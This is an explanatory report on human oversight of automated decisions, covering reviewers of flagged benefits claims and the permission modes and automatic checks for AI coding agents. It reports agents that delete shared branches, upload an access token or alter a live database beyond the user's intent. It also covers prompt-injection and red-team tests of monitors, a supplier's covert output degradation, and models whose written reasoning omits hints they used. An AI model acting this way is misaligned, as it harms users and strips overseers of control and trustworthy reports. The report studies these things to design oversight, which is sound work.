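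Tempe police found that the operator had been watching an episode of *The Voice*, a television talent show, instead of the road. An attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg sooner and stopped, so it would be wrong to blame the crash on action suppression alone. According to Transport Topics, the causes listed by the safety board included the operator's inattention, Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, and Herzberg's crossing at night while probably impaired by drugs. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, and the board found that removing the second had increased the demands on the remaining operator and taken away a safeguard.

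Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for faults that lie elsewhere. She calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A benefits reviewer who has seven minutes per claim, and whose signature is on every wrong decision, is in a similar position.

### What happens when people check machines

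Even attentive reviewers are prone to automation bias, which takes two forms. A reviewer may uphold a wrong flag because the tool raised it, or may overlook an obvious error in a claim because the tool did not flag it. More time helps with the first mistake only if the reviewer uses it to look for reasons the tool could be wrong, and it does not help with the second if the reviewer never opens the claim.

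The Straits Times column gives several examples. Drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exit. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for a similar behaviour, in which a person gives up control and adopts the AI's judgement as their own.

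The examples come from very different settings, and none gives a rate that an office could apply to its own reviewers. According to The Straits Times, the tendency persists even after people are warned about it, so a warning in the training manual is unlikely to be enough.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people alone outperformed it, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

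A careful reviewer can make a tool's results less accurate. Suppose a tool answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a reviewer changes ten of its answers. If three of those ten were wrong and seven were right, the number of correct answers falls to 86. The reviewer improves on the tool only if more than half of the changed answers were wrong, which is hard to achieve when mistakes are rare and look like correct answers.

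The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, and in many of them the person had no information that the system lacked. A benefits reviewer is often better placed than the people in those experiments, because only 150 of the tool's 800 flags at a threshold of 70 are correct, and the reviewer can telephone the claimant, which the tool cannot.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI model had given to 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer where the AI seemed likely to award undeserved points. The workshops recorded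 what people experienced and wanted, but did not test whether selective checking finds more errors. The benefits office could test that by giving two groups of reviewers the same claims and the same hours, with one group checking every claim and the other checking selectively.

### Whether review is an empty form

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued from evidence of this kind that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools easier to adopt and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

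One reply is that the quality of review depends on its design. In the pooled experiments, there were gains where the person had the advantage over the tool, so an office can send reviewers the cases in which they know or can find out something the tool can't. It can also ask them to write down a provisional view before they see the score. Aviation offers some encouragement too, as airlines have learned to train pilots in how automation fails and to have them fly by hand from time to time to keep the skill they need when they take over.

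Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant whose hours changed halfway through the month needs someone to hear an explanation that the form had no box for. If the office refuses the claim, the claimant also needs someone to give reasons and answer for them. A more accurate tool would not meet either need.

Green's criticism still partly holds after both replies. A reviewer can't give the claimant a hearing without time to read the explanation, and can't fairly be held responsible for a result they have no power to change. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. An office that can't meet these conditions for 1,000 claims may be able to meet them for 300. If it can't meet them for any, it would be more honest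 to stop claiming that people review the decisions, and to reconsider whether the tool should affect payments at all.

### Signs that review has failed

The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers overrule the tool, is the easiest sign to check, but the office needs something to compare it with. At a threshold of 70, 650 of the tool's 800 flags are false alarms, so careful reviewers would clear roughly 81 percent of the flagged claims. If they clear only 5 percent, or 40 claims, they are upholding at least 610 false alarms.

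A reviewer may need only a few seconds to dismiss a repeated entry, but can't read four payslips and a tenancy agreement that quickly. The office should therefore check review times separately for the longest files, and look at runs of decisions that a reviewer signed within the same minute. Long review times are weak evidence of careful reading, since a claim can stay open on a screen while the reviewer is at lunch.

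A better test is to mix claims with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, after telling staff that this will happen and making sure no real payment depends on the result. Reviewing 20 of these claims a month would take about three hours, at nine minutes each. Twenty claims give only a rough detection rate, but after six months the office would have 120, enough to estimate the rate to within about nine percentage points.

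Other signs need no experiment:

- Reviewers can't say what raised a score, even on claims they have just decided.
- Two reviewers who see the same claim agree with the tool more often than they agree with each other when the score is hidden.
- Appeals succeed often, and the reasons were already in the file.
- Overrides require a written explanation or a supervisor's approval, while agreement takes one click.
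- The number of flags has grown since the last budget, and the number of reviewers has not.

If a manager finds these signs and the time available works out to four and a half minutes per claim, the office should raise the threshold or find more reviewing hours before sending the reviewers on a course.

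## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one, or leaving it to an automatic check

The benefits office's reviewers together check about 800 flagged claims a month, while a software developer who works with an AI agent may have to approve or refuse hundreds of its actions in a day. If the office's developers use an agent to maintain the program that pays claimants, the office has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's permission.

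An agent can do harm while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company in which the agent went further than the user intended while working on their task. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, from a shared server. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database.

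### What each arrangement costs

The office could have the agent ask the user before each action, confine the agent so it cannot reach anything important, let an automatic check allow or block each action, or let the agent act without asking.

| Arrangement | Interruptions | Set-up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | Many | None | The user approves without reading |
| Confine the agent | Few | Somebody has to configure each new tool or connection | Damage to whatever the agent can still reach |
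| Automatic check | Few | Little, though a list of trusted systems helps | The check lets a harmful action through |
| Ask nothing | None | None | Every mistake takes effect |

Asking a person to approve each action takes the most time when an agent works for hours or a developer runs several agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) argues that reviewing every command then becomes the bottleneck. People who see many approval prompts may also stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

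Confinement limits what an action can reach once it runs, while the other arrangements determine whether it runs at all, so an organisation can combine confinement with any of them. Its drawback is upkeep, because somebody has to make an opening in the enclosure for any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can read files but asks before most edits and commands. A second mode also lets it edit files in the project, and a third allows only actions approved in advance. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes but normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. Auto mode uses an automatic check. The last mode skips almost all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or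 virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the real system.

### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews most of the agent's commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without this check, since developers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.

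The check compares each action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletions or sending private data outside the organisation, and with what the user asked for. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

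The check has two stages, like the benefits office's payslip screening. A fast filter runs first, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter would block. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages, measured on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

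| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to 40. But it also raises the number of overreaching actions missed from three or four in 52 to about nine. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

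Anthropic could have used the filter alone and missed fewer dangerous actions, but an agent wrongly blocked on one action in 12 would be tiresome to use, and some users would probably switch the check off. The benefits office makes the same choice between missed cases and false alarms with its threshold. Customers can add rules to the check, but Anthropic decided how cautious each stage should be.

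### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for customers on its Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Manual mode remained the default, so developers had to turn auto mode on, and administrators could disable it. At the time, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. It added support in early June for customers who use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and made auto mode generally available on 10 July.

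Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers, and those who pay by usage or go through a cloud company, would still have to choose it. Anthropic said it planned to change their default in the coming month, after giving administrators time to review the change.

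The enterprise default changed on 28 September. Since then, according to Anthropic's release notes, new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless somebody has set another default. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Enterprise sessions on versions of Claude Code older than 2.1.283 also start in Manual mode, so two colleagues may have different defaults if only one has updated.

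| Date in 2026 | Starting mode | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Manual for everybody, with auto mode as an option on the Team plan | Anthropic set the default, and users could opt in |
| 14 August | Auto on Pro, Max and Team | Anthropic, unless a user or administrator had set a default |
| 28 September | Auto on enterprise and all other plans | Anthropic, with the same exception |
| Late October | Auto in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | Anthropic, with settings for administrators |

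Anthropic let users who had set a different default keep it, though some got a one-time prompt asking if they wanted to switch. But an enterprise administrator who read in August that auto mode was optional and did nothing had a different default seven weeks later.

On 29 September Anthropic changed the default for some runs without a user present to auto mode, mainly those that go through a cloud company or send no usage data to Anthropic. On 16 October it changed the default back to Manual. With nobody there to answer a prompt, Manual mode refuses any action that needs approval. A nightly job with no mode set could therefore have stopped at a command in mid-September, run it in early October and stopped at it again at the end of the month.

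The October extension covers apps for general office work, such as Cowork, an agent that handles files and web pages. According to Anthropic, new Cowork tasks on enterprise plans still start with manual approval, except in Chrome's side panel, where they start with automatic approval. An administrator therefore has to check each product separately. In Cowork, one organisation-wide setting controls whether members can use automatic approval, and another controls whether new tasks start in it. Both are on by default.

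### What Anthropic tested before the August change

Anthropic's main argument for the new default was approval fatigue. In March it reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 percent. These figures alone don't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. Users had also been turning the prompts off. By June 2026, 62 percent had either used the mode that skips checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks skipped.

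Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by paying 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

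The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

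Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, so the study's design deserves scrutiny. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed data, so they probably read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. But knowing about the evaluation may also have made them more alert than usual. Some of the decline over long sessions may come from who was still working by then, since people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Auto mode's catch rate is also hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study.

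The study compares auto mode with people who click through prompts out of habit, not with people who review actions carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who examines every action, and that the mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organisation can accept that auto mode is a better default for most sessions and still keep manual approval for its payments database.

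### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

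This evidence comes from real projects, but the users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include 100 flagged manual sessions, about six of them with serious harm, and 300 flagged auto mode sessions, about seven of them with serious harm. Auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions overall, despite the lower percentage among its flagged sessions. Without the flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm per session.

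One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to skip checks altogether. The check has blocked something in about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it is doing useful work. But false alarms could account for all of those blocks. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and a session includes 26 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

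1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10 percent.

Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

Anthropic adds that, among the Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people using the mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Enthusiastic teams may have adopted it first, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. It is still plausible that auto mode saves time, because the agent no longer has to wait for a person to approve each action.

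Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check for two weeks with artificial cases designed to get past it. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate across Apollo's cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never saw some of these cases, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to known examples. Because Apollo built the cases to be difficult, 7 percent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

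### The equivalent settings in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode, the counterpart of auto mode, and a Full Access mode, the counterpart of skipping checks. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products by measuring how often hostile instructions in material an agent reads could lead it to do serious harm. The company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts per model.

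| Product and model | Mode | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models (average) | Checks skipped | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode, but nearly every attempt against its models failed even without auto mode, so the check could prevent very few. Codex's automatic check made more difference, reducing the success rate by more than two-thirds.

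Trajectory Labs developed its scenarios against an older Claude model, so they should not have favoured Anthropic. But it connected both agents to the browser with its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. A buyer choosing between the products should therefore test the current versions on its own work.

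### Approving a plan instead of each step

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, but the gap in rejection rates exaggerates the difference in scrutiny, because a plan usually contains more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because another approach would be simpler, but seldom has a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests. To measure how closely people read plans, somebody would have to plant mistakes in them, as Anthropic did with commands.

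Plans still have practical advantages for the user who reviews them. The user reviews a plan once, before the work starts, with the goal still in mind. A plan also puts the steps in context. A command to delete a folder is hard to judge alone, but a user who sees a plan to move the payment records to a new database and then delete the old one would know to ask about backups.

A user who approves a plan still has to decide how much control to keep afterwards. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally offers three options: approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. Auto mode is listed first, and a user who has read the plan closely may choose it without thinking about the permissions that come with it. The agent may also run into a problem the plan didn't cover, and the user won't have approved what it does next. For important work,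 the office could therefore approve the plan, let the automatic check handle routine steps, require a person's approval for a few named actions, and have a colleague review the finished change.

### What an administrator can fix

An administrator can set the mode in which everyone's terminal sessions start, but people can still switch to auto mode later. Preventing that requires a separate setting that removes auto mode. Removing it could backfire if developers skipped checks instead, so the administrator should look at what they currently do before removing it.

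Rules for particular actions allow finer control. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds that take effect before the automatic check. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code prompt the user before acting, for instance before sending code to a shared repository. A "deny" rule blocks the action, even in the mode that skips other checks, and neither the user nor the automatic check can override it.

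Administrators can also specify which code repositories, storage and internal services the check treats as trusted. By default these are only the project folder and the repositories connected to it, so the check may block routine work with the organisation's other systems until somebody lists them. Organisations can add softer rules to the check, but a developer's personal exceptions can override some of these, so any restriction that must apply to everybody belongs in a deny rule.

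Many developers write their rules for an agent in a plain-language file that it reads at the start of a session. The independent study *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that built-in controls can enforce few of the security rules in such files.

Only Anthropic can change the limit of three consecutive or 20 total blocks, and it can alter the standard rules in an update. Auto mode once let the agent send code without a prompt only to certain branches, such as the one it was working on. A later version extended this to almost every branch, including the main one. An administrator who had added an ask rule for sending code would have kept the prompt. Since 15 October, administrators have also been able to use the activity logs to distinguish the check's decisions from those of permission rules and count how often each blocks something.

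### A policy based on whether an action can be undone

The value of careful review depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agents used by the office's developers attempt 25,000 actions a year that normally require approval, and 25 of them would do harm. If developers approved out of habit and caught 14 percent of the harmful actions, as the testers did, about 22 of the 25 would go ahead. If the automatic check missed 17 percent, as it did with Anthropic's 52 real cases, about four would go ahead, but the check would also block about 100 harmless actions.

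Careful developers might let only one harmful action through. At 30 seconds per action, their reviews would take 208 hours a year and prevent three more harmful actions than the automatic check, or about 70 hours for each one prevented. That time is worth spending to stop an action that would erase the only copy of claimants' payment records, but not to save a file that a developer can restore in an hour.

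The office can avoid most of this review time by having developers review only the actions it can't undo. If there are 500 of these a year, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. Developers would see about two prompts per working day, few enough to read properly.

| Type of action | Example | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo and affects only the developer's copy | Editing program files, running tests | The agent goes ahead, and a colleague reviews the finished change | Auto mode |
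| Takes some work to undo, or affects colleagues | Sending code to the shared repository | The automatic check decides, or the developer does if the team wants a checkpoint | Auto mode, with an ask rule if needed |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Changing the live payment program, deleting records | A person approves each action | An ask rule set by the administrator |
| Never acceptable | Sending claimants' files to an outside service | The agent cannot do it | A deny rule, and no login that would permit it |

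An ask rule prompts whoever is running the session, possibly the same tired developer who started the task. If the office wants a second person to approve changes to the live payment program, it has to require that approval in the repository or the system that installs new versions. A login that cannot change the live database also protects the data, whatever mode the developer chooses.

The office should judge whether an action is reversible by its consequences, not only by its effect on files. Deleting a leaked document does not make outsiders forget it. The office can correct an underpayment, but the claimant may already have missed the rent. Version control restores only files that somebody has saved to it, and an untested backup may not work. The number of items an action affects also matters. Stopping one process is usually harmless, but Anthropic reports that its check prevented an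 agent from stopping processes on about 2,000 computing units at once.

If a risky action is common, the office may be able to make it reversible. It could copy the database before each change, or keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. Developers could then leave more of these actions to the automatic check, though this would take some storage and someone would have to test that the copies can be restored.

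## Deciding who can see what the system does

A developer who approves an agent's command needs to see the command, and a reviewer who checks a flagged claim needs to see why the tool flagged it. The benefits office's managers and claimants need different information, most of which would not fit on the reviewer's screen. A supplier that calls its product transparent may have only one of these groups in mind, so the office has to decide separately what each group can see.

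### What reviewers, managers and claimants need

Suppose a claimant with three part-time jobs gets a score of 82, and the reviewer sees that number and a red bar. To judge the claim, the reviewer needs the reasons for this score, for instance that the form declares 1,140 euros of income while the payslips add up to 1,310. The reviewer also needs to know whether the tax records arrived in time and how uncertain the score is. A note that 92 in 100 claims with similar scores were sound would give a very different impression from a red bar.

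Managers are responsible for the whole process, so they need to see logs, error rates and the current settings. Suppose the log shows that the tool scored 240 of the month's 800 flagged claims without tax records. A reviewer might notice a missing record now and then, but only someone who can count across claims would discover that the three-second limit regularly causes records to be missing.

The claimant needs to know that a tool flagged the claim and what they can dispute. If the office's letter mentions the 170-euro difference, the claimant can reply that one payslip includes back pay. Whether the law entitles people to such an explanation is a separate question.

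Information that serves one group does little for the others. A claimant who learns that 650 of 800 flags are false alarms has a reason to doubt the flag but nothing to put in a reply. Saving the reviewer's explanation for all 800 flags doesn't give managers an error rate unless somebody also establishes which claims were wrong. A reviewer with nine minutes per claim can't use a log of every query the tool ran.

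### What visibility costs

Every extra item on the screen takes time to read. At 90 seconds each, reading the explanations for 800 flagged claims would take 20 hours a month, a sixth of the office's 120 reviewing hours. The office would get some of that time back, because a reviewer who knows that the March payslip caused the flag can start there. The office can also show only the three facts that raised the score most and keep the rest one click away.

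Explanations also take time to compute, but the delay matters only if somebody is waiting. If each takes two seconds, the tool could produce them overnight for all 10,000 claims in under six hours, or for the 800 flagged claims in under half an hour. A chat assistant's users are waiting, but it can answer first and give its reasons on request.

Some of the information that suppliers withhold from buyers deserves protection. For example, competitors could train their own models on the written reasoning of a leading language model, a practice called distillation. An independent auditor can inspect such details under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the office.

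A log detailed enough for managers to reconstruct a decision may also contain private information, such as claimants' wages, rents and illnesses. To limit this exposure, the office can store a reference to each payslip instead of a copy, and let only named staff open the log. Explanations sent to claimants can also expose other people. If a letter mentions that a former partner gave a different address, the claimant learns what the partner told the office. The letter could say that the address is in doubt without naming the source.

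Publishing a rule helps cheats only if they can satisfy it without being honest. If claimants learn that a missing payslip raises the score, most will send the payslip, which is what the office wants. Knowing the threshold, however, helps only people who want to stay under it. The office can therefore tell claimants which facts raised their own score, but show the threshold only to staff and auditors. Somebody who applies every month could still learn from twelve explanations a year, which is another reason to check some low-scoring claims at random. Checking 1 percent of the 9,200 unflagged claims would take about 14 hours a month.

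If the threshold stays hidden from the public, an auditor has to be able to see it. Otherwise, nobody outside the office could object to a bad one. One reasonable way to divide access is as follows.

| Information | Reviewer | Managers | Claimant | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that raised this score | Yes | Yes | Yes, except other people's data | For a sample of claims |
| Missing records | Yes | Monthly totals | Yes | Monthly totals |
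| Error rate at similar scores | Yes | Yes | Overall figures | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full log | No | Named staff only | Entries about their own claim | For a sample of claims |
| Inner workings of the model | No | No | No | Yes, in confidence |

### File names in Claude Code

Anthropic made a disputed choice about what deserves developers' attention when it changed what Claude Code shows them. Earlier versions displayed each search pattern and the path of each file the agent read. Version 2.1.20, of 27 January 2026, replaced the paths with a count, such as "Read 4 files". Developers could easily have missed this in the release notes, where the closest entry mentions only that the summaries now use the present tense during a step and the past tense afterwards.

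Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the company's reasons on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. When Anthropic launched the product, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but it now often ran for minutes, hours or days. The resulting output could overwhelm people, and some terminals (the text windows in which the tool runs) display long output slowly. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He accepted that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

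Developers in the same discussion described what they had lost. One had often seen the agent open the wrong files and interrupted it to add context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer explained that in a large company's code, the word "payment" can appear in files for different parts of the business. He wanted to check in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place, then turn to other work. Several asked what use the number of files was. Others rejected the argument about slow terminals, pointing out that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades.

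Anthropic's first remedy was to change verbose mode, an optional setting that had shown much more detail. It now showed the file paths, and a keyboard shortcut revealed the agent's reasoning and other output. Many developers didn't realise that the mode had changed and kept objecting that it showed too much. Cherny agreed that the company should probably have renamed the mode. A developer who uses a screen reader had objected to having to choose between no information and all of it, because a sighted person can skip lines but a screen reader reads them out one by one.

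Anthropic also improved the default display. Since version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, Claude Code has shown the current file or search pattern beneath the summary while the agent works, according to Anthropic's changelog. This largely meets the technology officer's need without filling the screen with hundreds of lines, although a developer who looks away can still miss a file. On 1 April the company also corrected the count, which had included folder listings as file reads.

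Claude Code still logged the file reads on the developer's computer. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, describes an open-source tool that could reconstruct them. An organisation that kept the logs could investigate a mistake afterwards, but the developer had lost the chance to prevent it.

Cherny expected that Anthropic might hide more as models became more capable and people trusted them more. But how far to trust an agent depends on the work. A company that lets an agent edit its payroll program may want to see every file long after the average user has stopped checking them.

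### The agent's hidden reasoning

In a separate change, Anthropic stopped showing summaries of the model's reasoning by default in Claude Code. Since 1 April 2026, interactive sessions have generated them only if users turn them on in settings. In another Hacker News discussion, bcherny wrote that most people didn't look at the reasoning and that skipping the summaries made the product faster. He said the change affected only the interface, not how long or how well the model reasons.

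Some users in that discussion did read the reasoning. One said he stopped the agent when its reasoning went in the wrong direction, and another said the reasoning often revealed an instruction he had forgotten to give. A third had written software that interrupted his agents whenever certain words appeared in their reasoning, such as "pragmatic", which in his experience meant a poor fix was coming. Hiding the reasoning would disable this automatic control.

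Cherny acknowledged that hiding the reasoning also kept it out of the transcripts stored on users' computers. This made it harder to investigate complaints that the model was reasoning less, just after Anthropic had changed how much it reasoned. One user accused the company of hiding the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Nothing in the discussion proves that motive, and Cherny's explanation is plausible, but customers could no longer use their own transcripts to check it.

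Organisations that build their own products on Anthropic's models face a similar default. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, customers never receive the raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but Claude 5 and later models send none by default. An organisation that moves from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 will therefore stop getting summaries unless it adds a setting. It still pays for the reasoning, so if the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, the customer pays for 3,200 tokens and by default can read 200.

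Anthropic gives speed as the main benefit of leaving out the summary, since the answer starts to appear sooner. But it describes the delay from summarising as minimal on the same page, so an organisation that wants the summaries probably loses little speed by turning them on. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse, which several developers took to mean distillation by competitors.

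A supplier can also conceal that it has deliberately made an answer worse. In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden limits on what its model Claude Fable 5 would do for some AI research. Willison (2026) quotes its estimate that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. But a customer who got a weakened answer could not have told it from an ordinary mistake. Critics accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A visible refusal would have made the limit easier to get around, but customers would have known to look for help elsewhere.

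### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data is in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She was disputing a claim suppliers sometimes make, that they can't give reviewers reasons for a model's outputs because an accurate model is too complicated to explain.

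Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. On data from Florida, a short list of rules predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone reading the list could see that one rule uses gender and object to it, whereas Wisconsin's judges couldn't find out how COMPAS used gender.

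Rudin also criticised the common practice of using a second, simpler model to explain a complex one. If the explanation always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a reviewer can't tell which ones.

Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, since better complex models may exist. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, testing seven common machine-learning models against seven additive models on 20 sets of tabular data. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each fact and adds them up, so a person can see how much each fact mattered. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model may not do as well on a particular office's data, but the result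 makes it reasonable to ask the supplier to try one.

The argument doesn't extend to everything the office uses, because nobody has a short list of rules that can read a crumpled payslip or write software. But the office can use an opaque model to read the figures from the payslip and an additive model to calculate the score. A reviewer could then check the figures against the payslip and see what each figure contributed to the score.

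### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Even a model that people can understand may not help them catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw how the model calculated the price, and others saw only the result.

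Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload. A participant studying how the model weighs bathrooms may not notice that three is an odd number for a one-bedroom apartment. Online participants pricing apartments have less knowledge and less at stake than a benefits reviewer, so the effect may differ in size for reviewers, but an explanation probably still risks drawing their attention away from the case itself.

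Explanations from language models can also mislead because they are fluent whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

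Given the difference between explanations and sources, the reviewer's screen should probably show the evidence for the tool's finding. A message such as "The March payslip shows 610 euros, and the form declares 440", with a link to the payslip, lets the reviewer check the finding, whereas a reviewer who sees only "High risk because of income irregularities" has to trust the tool. The tool may have misread a figure or counted back pay as regular income, and the reviewer can discover either error by opening the payslip.

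The office can test its own display by adding claims with known errors to the work of two groups of reviewers and showing the reasons to only one group. The test would need many such claims. With 120 in each group, the difference between detection rates of 72 and 80 percent would be too small to distinguish from chance. Several offices that use the same tool could combine their results to get enough claims.

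### Reasoning that people can read

An AI agent's written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it reflects what actually determined the agent's behaviour. Anthropic tested this by giving models questions with hints about the answer and checking whether models that used the hints mentioned them in their reasoning. According to the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for current ones. A supervisor should therefore not assume that an agent is behaving well because its written reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

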